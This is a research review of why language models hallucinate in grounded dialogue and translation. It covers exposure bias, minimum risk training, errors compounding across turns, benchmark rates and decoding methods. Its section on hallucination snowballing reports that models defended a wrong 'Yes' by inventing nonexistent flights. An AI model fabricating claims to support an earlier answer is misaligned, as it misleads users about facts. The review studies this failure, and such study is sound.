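Exposure bias probably contributes to hallucination when a model translates an unfamiliar kind of text, although the main experiment changed other things besides exposure bias. Nobody appears to have tested this effect in knowledge-grounded dialogue. Exposure bias could help explain why some dialogue replies never return to the snippet, but it is a weaker explanation for why so many replies contain any hallucination.

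### Trusting the words already written

In teacher forcing, the gold prefix is a reliable guide to the next word and is often easier to use than the snippet, so a model may learn to depend on it too much. When the model generates a reply, it depends just as heavily on its own earlier words, some of which are wrong. One unsupported word then makes others more likely, and the snippet has less influence on the rest of the reply.

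Suppose that, according to the snippet, surfing waves are found mainly in the ocean but also in lakes and rivers, and the model writes "The best waves are in Hawaii". In ordinary text, mentions of beaches and holidays often follow "Hawaii", so a model that relies mostly on the prefix will probably add a second unsupported claim. A model that relies more on the snippet could mention lakes and rivers next.

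In their 2022 audit, Dziri and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that exposure bias might contribute to hallucination because a model "may over-rely on previously predicted words". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also lists exposure bias as a possible contributor and warns that errors can increase as the output gets longer. Dziri and colleagues name it as a possible cause again in their FaithDial paper, but the evidence they cite there comes from translation.

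### Minimum risk training

That evidence comes from Wang and Sennrich (2020), *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained models to translate German into English using only medical text, then tested them on medical text and on four unfamiliar kinds: IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. They retrained the same models with a method that uses no gold prefixes, to see whether this reduced hallucination.

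The method is minimum risk training. For each source sentence x with gold translation y, the model generates candidate translations ỹ, and training minimises their expected penalty:

risk = ∑₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ∑ỹ P(ỹ | x) Δ(ỹ, y)

The penalty Δ was 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score, so a candidate that shared few word sequences with the gold translation got a penalty close to 1. There are too many possible translations to sum over, so Wang and Sennrich sampled four per sentence and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

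Suppose two candidates each have a probability of 0.5. One is on an unrelated subject and has a penalty of 0.9, and the other is a fair translation with a penalty of 0.5. The risk is 0.70. Moving the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8 lowers it to 0.58, so training makes the fair translation more likely. Because the model generated both candidates, it learns from the kind of prefix it will have to continue at test time.

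Two native German speakers judged the translations, including 500 from each system on the unfamiliar text. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source.

| Training | Hallucination, unfamiliar text | Hallucination, medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 35% | 2% |
| The same, then minimum risk | 29% | not reported |
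| Maximum likelihood with label smoothing | 33% | 1% |
| The same, then minimum risk | 26% | not reported |

Label smoothing trains a model to give a little probability to words other than the reference word. Both reductions are statistically significant, though the drop from 35% to 29% is only barely so.

One test sentence, from the Koran, is an instruction not to listen to those who deny the truth. The ordinary model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines". The first two words are a reasonable start, but the rest resembles a medicine leaflet. After minimum risk training, the model produced "Do not apply to dleugner", which includes a garbled attempt at the German word for a denier. Wang and Sennrich prefer this to a complete hallucination. However, only fluent translations could count as hallucinations, so some of the reduction may come from wrong translations becoming less fluent,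 not more accurate. This probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, because average BLEU on the unfamiliar text also rose, from 11.2 to 12.0 with label smoothing.

### Random sentences as distractors

Wang and Sennrich also examined what happens after a hallucination begins. They paired each correct translation of an unfamiliar text with a distractor, a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. They then fed both sentences to the model word by word and recorded the probability it gave each next word.

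The ordinary model clearly preferred the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, it gave similar probabilities to the words of the correct translation and those of the distractor, a sentence unrelated to the source. Minimum risk training raised the later probabilities for both, but more for the correct translation.

In a hypothetical example, the correct translation is ten times as likely as a hallucinated one at each of the first three words and equally likely at every later word. It is then 1,000 times as likely overall, however long the sentence is. If it were also twice as likely at each of 17 later words, it would be about 130 million times as likely. Without that continuing penalty, little prevents the model from finishing a hallucination once it has produced the opening words.

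The distractors were medical sentences, so a model trained on medical text would assign them high probability whatever the source. However, Wang and Sennrich report similar trends when the correct translations were medical too, which makes familiarity with medical text a less likely explanation. On medical text, the model preferred the correct opening words much more strongly, which may be why it hallucinated so rarely there, even though it relied too much on its prefix later in the sentence.

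### Wider searches

If hallucinated translations score poorly mainly because their first words are unlikely, a decoding method that keeps more candidates should produce more hallucinations. Beam search keeps the k most likely partial translations at each step and returns the best complete one. With a larger k, a hallucination with an unlikely opening has a better chance of remaining a candidate until its likelier later words offset that opening.

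The hallucination rates on unfamiliar text, for the models with label smoothing, rose as this predicts.

| Beam size k | Maximum likelihood | Then minimum risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

The annotators judged only 200 translations per system at beam sizes 1 and 50. If the samples were independent, the ordinary model's increase from 27% to 39% is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. But the advantage of minimum risk training at either size could be due to chance, and so could its smaller increase (8 points against 12). BLEU gives slightly better evidence that minimum risk training makes large beams less harmful. Between beam sizes 4 and 50, BLEU fell by 1.8 for the ordinary model and 1.1 after minimum risk training. Without label smoothing, BLEU fell by less than half a point for both.

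A beam size of 1 is greedy search, which also produced the least hallucination when Dziri and colleagues compared decoding methods on OpenDialKG. The audit sampled words at random, so a single draw could produce an unlikely opening without that opening having to rank highly in a search.

### Two changes at once

Minimum risk training changes both the prefixes a model trains on and the objective, which penalises translations unlike the gold one much more heavily than maximum-likelihood training does. That heavier penalty would discourage hallucination even if a model's own prefixes did no harm. Wang and Sennrich's conclusion that exposure bias is "partially to blame" is plausible, but their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

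If minimum risk training removed exposure bias completely and did nothing else, the bias would account for 6 of 35 points, or 7 of 33, which is about a fifth of the hallucination on unfamiliar text. The true share could be higher, since a limited amount of retraining may not undo everything the model learned before. But the change of subject mattered far more, because the same model also continued from its own words on medical text and hallucinated only 1% to 2% of the time.

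### How much the source counts

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the supposed over-reliance directly. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score of the word the model rates most likely. It works back through the network layer by layer, dividing that score among the inputs without changing the total. The shares due to the source sentence and to the prefix therefore always add up to one:

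Rₜ(source) + Rₜ(prefix) = 1

For the first word there is no prefix, so the source has the whole share. Its share then declines as the translation gets longer.

Voita and colleagues gave an English-to-French model prefixes from human translations, from its own translations, and from unrelated French sentences. The source's share of influence on the model's predictions fell sharply with an unrelated prefix, even a single word. It was higher with the model's own prefixes than with human ones, perhaps because the model's translations were simpler. The source therefore lost influence when the prefix did not match it, not merely because the model was continuing its own text.

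Voita and colleagues then compared training methods. Minimum risk training raised the source's share with both the model's own prefixes and unrelated ones. Word dropout, which replaced 10% of the words in the gold translations with random words during training, did the same. This result is useful because word dropout alters the prefixes without adding a penalty for whole translations. But random words also make a prefix less informative, so a model would learn to rely on it less even without exposure bias. They did not count hallucinations in these experiments.

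They also found that models trained on more data relied more on the source, although all the models used teacher forcing. That fits Schmidt's argument that exposure bias is largely a failure to generalise.

Studies disagree about whether a low source share indicates hallucination. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested a related measure on 3,415 German-to-English translations, 323 of which human annotators had labelled as hallucinations. Some of the hallucinations were fully detached, meaning the source supported none of their content. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the fully detached translations, 67.4% of the translations it flagged were fully detached, compared with 31.0% for a simple measure based on the model's own probabilities. For hallucinations of every kind, the figures were 12.5% and 13.9%. A low source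 share therefore identifies fully detached translations much better than partly wrong ones.

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) found no such drop. They made a model hallucinate by misspelling words in the source, changing their capitalisation, or inserting an extra word. The source's share of influence was slightly higher in the hallucinated translations than in the good ones, but that influence came from a small part of the source and hardly changed from one word to the next. A model can evidently hallucinate by using its source badly as well as by neglecting it, and the over-reliance account explains only neglect.

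There is more direct evidence that a bad prefix can cause hallucination in translation. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes a test in which researchers added an unknown-word marker to the prefix. They kept only the cases where a reasonable translation turned into one with almost no overlap with the original, and found that the model largely ignored the source in them. Because of this selection, the result can't show how often a bad prefix causes hallucination. An unknown-word marker is also not a typical model mistake.

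### Defending a wrong first answer

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) describes hallucination snowballing, in which a model gives a wrong answer and then makes false claims to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight routes. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then explained the answer.

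The flight questions come closest to grounded dialogue because the prompt supplied all the facts. Each prompt listed twelve one-way flights among cities named by letters, and the model had to determine whether a series of flights connected two of them. The correct answer was always "No". When a model answered "Yes", it described a route that included a flight missing from the list or a break between flights. Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model in a new session whether the invented part was valid.

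| Flight questions | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Wrong answers whose false claim the model later rejected | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| Wrong answers when told to think step by step | 27.8% | 4.2% |

The models had the information to reject the false flights and usually did so when asked about them separately. Zhang and colleagues argue that finding a route takes several steps of reasoning, while the opening "Yes" or "No" allows only one. Once a model has written "Yes", a coherent explanation must include a route. The effect of telling the model to think step by step supports this account, because the instruction postpones the answer, but it also gives the model more room to work out the problem.

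Zhang and colleagues call exposure bias the likely cause, but they did not test this. People who write "Yes, there is a route" have usually found one, so the training text rarely follows that opening with a failed search, which fits the exposure-bias account. But OpenAI had trained both models partly on their own answers, using human feedback, so they had not learned from gold prefixes alone. They may also simply have learned that an explanation should agree with the answer before it. Checking one flight is easier than finding a route, so the models' later rejection of the false claim does not prove that the word "Yes" produced it. A stronger test would have forced the models to begin with "No" and examined the explanation that followed.

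Similar problems occur in dialogue. If someone asks "Do you surf?" and the model begins with "Yes", it will probably have to invent some experience to continue naturally.

### From translation to dialogue

The hallucinations that Wang and Sennrich counted most resemble what the audit calls full hallucination. Over-reliance might explain part of GPT-2's high rate of full hallucination if replies that open with small talk tend not to return to the snippet. It is less able to explain the overall rate, which counts any reply with at least one unsupported claim.

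A correct opening can lead a model into a familiar phrase that the source does not support, as when the model followed "Do not" with text about driving and machines. It might have continued the same way if a human translator had written "Do not". Such a mistake reflects poor use of the source and can occur without any mismatch between training and test prefixes.

Gold prefixes in translation also usually match the source, whereas most gold replies in Wizard of Wikipedia contain hallucination. A model trained on those replies therefore often practices continuing from unsupported words. Some of that practice teaches it to add more small talk, which is inherited hallucination. FaithDial is closer to the situation the exposure-bias account describes, because nearly all of its gold prefixes are faithful. The account therefore fits T5's excess of 17.6 points on FaithDial better than it fits the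 audit's results, though something else must still cause the first error.

The effect of the source is harder to predict. A typical snippet in Wizard of Wikipedia is no longer than a long sentence, but it constrains a reply much less than a source sentence constrains its translation. A translation has to convey the whole sentence, while a reply may use one fact and fill the rest with agreement or a question. Since many of the reply's words depend little on the snippet, a model could learn to neglect the source. But a reply can also change direction more easily. After an unsupported remark about Hawaii, a new sentence about waves on lakes would be acceptable, whereas a translation that has gone wrong cannot start again.

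The experiment is also difficult to repeat with the same penalty in dialogue, where a message can be answered in many ways. BLEU would penalise many faithful replies because they share few words with the gold one. If the gold reply were "I absolutely love to surf", minimum risk training would reward the model for repeating that hallucination.

### Whether unsupported sentences follow one another

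Recent work on summaries is some evidence against a strong effect. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and other models. They estimated how often an unfaithful sentence followed a faithful one, an unfaithful one, or one of their other classes. Apart from a class with very little data, the confidence intervals for these rates overlapped. Comparisons between sentences two, three and four places apart gave similar results.

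This makes a large effect between sentences unlikely, at least in summaries. Qwen3-8B was unfaithful in 32% of its sentences and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 3%, and pooling models that differ this much should by itself have made unfaithful sentences cluster. But only about 300 sentences were unfaithful, so a difference of a few percentage points could have gone undetected. Each sentence of a summary may also draw on a different part of the document, giving the model a chance to recover from an earlier error.

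*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports how often hallucinated words follow one another in RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 labelled answers based on supplied text. A word was hallucinated with probability 0.902 if the previous word was, and 0.006 if it was not. Much of this difference arises because annotators mark whole phrases. If a model invents the date "12 March 1998", they mark all three words, although there is only one error. The median hallucinated stretch was five tokens long, so these figures mostly reflect the length of false claims and can't show whether one false claim leads to another.

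Sorting errors by meaning is also not enough to show that exposure bias caused them. *Seeing Far and Clearly* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether later hallucinations in 500 image descriptions followed logically from the first or were independent of it. But a later error can follow logically from an earlier one and still have a separate cause, such as a misread image. *PHRBench* (2026) comes closer to an experiment by adding either a true or a false statement to a question. However, it puts the false statement in the question, while exposure bias concerns errors in the model's own output.

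### An experiment on the prefix

Nobody appears to have corrupted or repaired the beginning of a grounded reply and then measured how well the snippet supports the rest. Researchers could do this with FaithDial conversations and a model that writes replies of two or more sentences:

1. Let the model reply until it makes its first unsupported claim, and stop it at the end of that claim.
2. Make a repaired copy in which an editor replaces the claim with a supported one of similar length and tone. Make another copy in which the editor rewords the claim but leaves it unsupported, to check whether editing itself changes the result.
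3. Have the model continue from each version several times, with the same decoding method.
4. Ask raters to judge only the new claims against the snippet, without telling them which version came before.

The raters should not count words that merely finish the original claim. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) uses a similar distinction, separating tokens by their position within a hallucinated stretch. Let U be the share of continuations that contain a new unsupported claim. The effect of the error is then

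D = U(original prefix) − U(repaired prefix)

If U were 40% after the original prefixes and 30% after the repaired ones, a study would need about 350 independent continuations from each kind of prefix to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

A positive D would show that one hallucination leads to another, but it would not show that exposure bias is the cause, because the model could be imitating how people continue from such remarks. Researchers could check this by asking people to continue the same prefixes and calculating D for their continuations.

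An experiment to isolate exposure bias would also need to vary the training prefixes while keeping the loss the same. *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (Calderon, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a suitable method, in which a small model is trained to match a larger model's probabilities for each next word. The larger model can supply these probabilities after any prefix, including one the small model generated. In one test, a small T5 began an output and a larger T5 finished it. At almost every stage of training, the result had a higher BLEU score than if the small model had continued alone, so the larger model seems able to guide the smaller one even after an imperfect start. Calderon and colleagues did not measure whether the source supported the output.

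For dialogue, researchers could train one copy of a small model on faithful human prefixes and another on prefixes it generates itself. Both copies would use the same snippets and the same larger model as teacher. If exposure bias makes hallucination spread within a reply, D should be smaller for the copy trained on its own prefixes. If D is the same for both, the spread has another cause, such as a general failure to use the snippet.

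## Do a model's own earlier turns lead it to hallucinate later in a conversation?

A model's earlier mistakes can lead it to make new ones, at least in arithmetic, where accuracy falls when researchers plant errors in the conversation. The evidence from grounded conversation is weaker. Many recent models hallucinate more in later turns, and in one study of conversations about images, models hallucinated more when they could see the earlier turns. But nobody appears to have tested this in a controlled experiment on a dialogue model that replies from a supplied passage.

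### Tests with human-written histories

In the 2022 audit, as in most tests, people had written all the earlier turns, so the audit could not measure whether a hallucination in one of a model's replies makes another more likely in its next reply.

Human-written turns are often unsupported too. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the three turns before a reply normally include one earlier wizard reply, and the audit's linguists found hallucination in 62% of wizard replies. A model tested on this dataset therefore often continues the role of a speaker who has just made an unsupported claim, such as that they love surfing, which might encourage more small talk.

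The FaithDial results offer a rough check, because the conversation histories in its test set are mostly faithful, while those in the original test set are mostly not. T5 trained on FaithDial hallucinated in 23.2% of its replies on the FaithDial test set and 24.2% on the original one. For T5 trained on the original replies, the rates were 55.8% and 48.0%, so it hallucinated slightly less often with the unfaithful histories. Chance could explain both differences. With only 200 replies per test, the true increase for the model trained on FaithDial could be as large as about 9 points. The two test sets also do not contain exactly the same conversations.

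Newer benchmarks can have the opposite problem. In the MTRAG conversations, annotators had corrected most of the earlier answers, so the history is cleaner than one a live system would produce. Katsis and colleagues also used Mixtral 8x22B to generate a synthetic version of the benchmark, limiting conversations to eight turns because longer ones tended to have repetitive questions and a higher likelihood of hallucinated answers.

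### How much compounding could add

Suppose a model hallucinates with probability a after a faithful reply of its own and with probability b after a hallucinated one. If mₜ is its hallucination rate at turn t, then

mₜ = a + (b − a) mₜ₋₁

and in a long conversation the rate settles at a / (1 − b + a). The table shows what happens when a is 20%, which is also the rate for the first reply.

| b | Second reply | Third reply | Long conversation |
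|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 60% | 28% | 31% | 33% |
| 90% | 34% | 44% | 67% |

If a hallucination only moderately raises the risk of another in the next reply, the overall rate rises little, because most replies follow a faithful one. For example, if the risk is 20% after a faithful reply and 30% after a hallucinated one, the long-run rate is about 22%, compared with 20% if there were no effect. The rate could be higher if the model reacts to its whole history rather than only its last reply.

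A test with faithful histories measures only a, so it underestimates the rate in a live conversation. A test with Wizard of Wikipedia histories can overestimate it. If 62% of the earlier replies are unsupported and b is 60%, the measured rate would be about 45%, whereas the model would settle at 33% in a conversation of its own. (This assumes that it reacts to a person's unsupported reply as it would to one it had written.)

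### A running sum with planted errors

The clearest evidence that errors lead to more errors comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user named a word, and the model added that word's number to a running total and reported the new total. If the user named "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct answers were 88 and then 57. The prompt contained every fact the model needed, as a snippet should in grounded dialogue.

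Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested got the first turn right. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on. This decline reflects new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward, because they counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that answered 90 and then 59 in the example would have made one mistake, not two.

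Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own errors. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, which they attribute to length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

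Larger models stayed accurate over more turns when the history was correct. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing patterns in the text, including patterns of mistakes. The same ability lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

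The model had not written the planted answers, so the experiment shows that errors on the model's side of a conversation do harm, but not that a model's own errors influence it more than planted ones. Unsupported wizard replies in a test history could therefore have a similar effect.

### Thinking and shorter histories

Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations:

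- The developers trained these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task. This may have weakened the tendency to continue the text in the likeliest way.
- The models' reasoning does not stay in the conversation history. Each turn starts with fresh reasoning, which may reduce the influence of earlier turns.

The reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation. The models presumably added up the words again from the user's messages. The experiment can't rule out the first explanation, because the same models had both the training and the fresh start. Leaving the old reasoning in the history could separate the two explanations.

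Gemma3 models asked to reason step by step stopped doing so after a few turns unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the history. Even when it stayed, planted errors lowered their accuracy. When told to recheck their previous total, Gemma3 models did better at first but ran out of room for the extra text, while the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

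Shortening the history worked better. Gemma3-12B kept going for longer when it was given only the most recent turns, and the shorter the history, the better it did. However, this reduces the length of the context as well as the errors in it. It also suits a running sum, where the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, whereas a person chatting about surfing may refer to something from ten turns ago.

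Sinha and colleagues looked for the same problem in more realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed attempts by AI agents. They estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. No experiment confirmed these judgements about what went wrong.

### Carrying an error forward

A model can also repeat an old error without making a new one. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separates the parts of a similar task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write how many records it had seen, copy a code, add two numbers and copy a random token. If it had already seen the code, it had to say so instead of adding the numbers.

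The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either of two machines. Errors in copying codes and adding numbers did not clearly increase, although the results don't exclude a doubling. But the chance of a first mistake in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model sometimes failed to recognise a code from 150 or more steps earlier, and sometimes reported a new code as a repeat.

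Self-conditioning may not explain this rise. Serval found a similar rise when counting only steps where the model had made no earlier errors of any kind (3 errors in 2,682 steps, then 5 in 385). The error counts are small, but they suggest that a long history can cause mistakes even when the history itself is correct.

Serval then made one of the counter's values 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the counter was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. The model had kept adding one correctly, so under Sinha and colleagues' scoring it would have made no new mistakes. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to the right value within two steps.

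Adding irrelevant text before each message also made the counter go wrong in all 20 runs, and useful text, such as a list of codes already seen, had the same effect. In a shorter test with the irrelevant text, the counter went wrong in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when an exact reminder came before every message. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again.

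Both studies concern arithmetic and record-keeping, not grounded conversation. Dialogue should be less vulnerable, because a running total depends on every earlier turn, while a dialogue model can usually write a faithful reply from the new snippet alone. But the snippet it receives at each turn rarely corrects old errors. If the model has invented a hidden cove with great waves, a snippet about surfing on lakes will contain nothing about the cove.

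### Replacing a model's earlier replies

In 2025, Laban and colleagues found that models did much worse when they received their instructions over several turns than when they received them all at once. The models answered too early, made unsupported assumptions and then relied on their own previous answers. Laban and colleagues concluded that models that go wrong in a conversation do not recover.

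That comparison does not show that the earlier replies were the cause, since the user's instructions also arrived in pieces. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They ran the same kind of conversation on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. Scores fell by 0.14 to 0.22, depending on the model, when the user gave the instructions in pieces. They then replayed the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged".

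Replacing the model's earlier replies with a single word raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering about a seventh of the loss. The earlier replies therefore did some harm, but most of the loss had other causes. In a smaller test, repeating the word to match the length of the original reply gave the same improvement, so the benefit did not come simply from a shorter history.

The effect varied widely by task and model. Removing the model's earlier replies raised scores by 0.22 on tasks that required calling software functions but lowered them by 0.13 on programming tasks, where the model may have needed its earlier drafts. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its replies. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these answers might have changed on a second attempt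 anyway. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most effective edits to single replies, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

Two of the six tasks resemble grounded dialogue, because the model describes a table or summarises documents that the user supplies. Removing the earlier replies made little difference on average in either task, which is some evidence against a strong effect when a source is available. However, the scores measured how similar a description was to a reference, or a summary's coverage and citations, so an unsupported remark might hardly have affected them.

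*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in ordinary conversations, replacing a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often gave answers of similar quality. More than a third of the users' messages made sense on their own. The study also describes "context pollution", in which hallucinations, reasoning errors and habits of style spread from one reply to later ones. This shows that the problem occurs in real conversations, but not how much hallucination it accounts for.

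### Rates in recent models

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination in conversations between models and a simulated user. Each conversation began with a question about law, research, medical guidelines or programming. Another language model then read the conversation and asked two follow-up questions, so the tested model answered each follow-up with its own earlier answers in the history.

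The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge searched for the source, read its text where possible, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist, the citation details were wrong, or the text did not fully support the claim. For programming, it looked for packages and functions that did not exist and gave one verdict per answer. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

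| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
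| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

These models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The rates aren't comparable with the audit's because Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, gave the models no passage, and mostly counted claims, while the audit counted whole replies.

The versions with web search come closest to grounded dialogue, since they could consult sources before answering. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with search gave a bad reference for only 6.4% of its claims, but the cited source failed to support 51.6% of them. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 7.0% and 29.5%. Some of these failures may have occurred because the models could not open PDF papers.

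Hallucination generally became more common from the first turn to the third in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues argue that the models were conditioning on their own mistakes, as in the running-sum experiment. But the questions also changed between turns. A follow-up may ask about a more obscure detail, or about a court case that the model invented. In programming the rate fell over the conversation, which they attribute to the questions becoming narrower. If a change of question can lower the rate in one subject, it could also raise it in the others. Asking the same third question in two versions of the conversation, one with the model's original answers and one with corrected answers, would show how much the earlier mistakes matter.

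*KnowMT-Bench* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It scores factual answers in multi-turn conversations, mainly by checking them against a reference answer and a list of required facts. It also tested progressively noisier earlier turns, and accuracy fell steadily while hallucination rose sharply. This is good evidence that a bad history can cause hallucination in factual conversation. The result doesn't show how bad a model's own history usually is, and matching a reference answer is a different standard from staying faithful to a supplied passage.

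### Copied errors and new ones

A dialogue model that invents a cove and recommends it twice has copied its own error. If it then describes a surf shop beside the cove, it has made a new error that depends on the first. Both are hallucinations, and correcting the first mention could prevent both the repetition and the surf shop claim. That correction would not prevent a later error unrelated to the cove, unless the first mistake had made the model more likely to invent things in general.

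Fan and colleagues measured copying by checking whether incorrect references from the first answer appeared again later in the research conversations.

| Model | Incorrect references in first answer | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
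| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Copying probably accounts for only a small part of the later errors. If GPT-5.2 made as many incorrect references in each later answer as in its first, it made about 330 over the two later turns. The 34 repeated references would account for 10% to 20% of these, depending on whether each appeared once or twice. For Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives 2% to 4%. The other incorrect references were new, although some may have resulted from earlier mistakes in ways this count doesn't include. Thinking did not consistently reduce copying. The share was lower with thinking for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, but higher for GPT-5.

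Copying may matter more in conversations about a single source. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested five fairly small models that answer questions about images. Each model answered the questions both with and without the earlier conversation. With it, one automatic measure of hallucination rose by 11.7 points, and a measure of faithfulness fell by 5.6 points. The models also described less of the image and tended to repeat and extend their earlier claims instead of describing new details.

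This is the closest of these studies to knowledge-grounded dialogue because an image, like a snippet, determines which claims have support. However, removing the history removed the earlier questions and correct answers along with the mistakes, and it shortened the input. The results also don't separate repeated claims from new ones, so a model that made only one false claim but repeated it in every answer would score badly on each turn.

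## How does the choice of decoding method change the hallucination rate?

Models tend to hallucinate more when they sample words than when they pick the most likely ones. In a 2021 study, GPT-2's hallucination rate ranged from 21% with greedy search to 40% with top-k sampling. But favoring likely words could also raise the rate if a model's most likely replies are unsupported.

### Choosing one word

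Suppose that, according to the snippet, surfing waves occur mainly in the ocean, with some in lakes and rivers. The model has written "Surfers find most of their waves in the" and gives six words these probabilities (invented figures):

| ocean | Pacific | sea | winter | tropics | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The snippet supports "ocean" and, a little loosely, "sea". Each of the other four words would add an unsupported detail.

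Greedy search picks the most likely word, "ocean". Full sampling draws a word at random according to these probabilities. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely words, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of most likely words whose total probability reaches a threshold p, so the set is smaller when the probability is concentrated on a few words and larger when it is spread over many.

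Temperature changes the word probabilities before the model samples from them. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature T below 1 shifts probability toward the likeliest words, while a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly.

| Decoding method | Possible words | Chance of an unsupported word |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | ocean | 0% |
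| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | all six | 26% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 3 | ocean, Pacific, sea | 30% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.5 | ocean, Pacific | 36% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | ocean, Pacific, sea, winter | 38% |
| Full sampling | all six | 43% |
| Sampling at temperature 2 | all six | 54% |

A stricter cutoff doesn't always reduce hallucination. Lowering p from 0.8 to 0.5 in nucleus sampling would exclude "sea" and raise the chance of choosing an unsupported word from 30% to 36%.

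Beam search compares longer stretches of text than greedy search does. With a beam size of two, it keeps both "ocean" and "Pacific" as candidates. Suppose the model gives "ocean" a probability of 0.45 and "Pacific" 0.25, and would then end the sentence with a probability of 0.4 after "ocean" and 0.9 after "Pacific". The two continuations have probabilities of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so beam search can return "Pacific" even though greedy search would choose "ocean".

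### GPT-2 on OpenDialKG

For their Neural Path Hunter paper, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2 on OpenDialKG, giving it the conversation and the facts that the human speaker had picked for each reply. They then collected 300 replies from each of five decoding methods. Three crowdworkers compared each reply with the facts and labelled it hallucinated, faithful or generic by majority vote.

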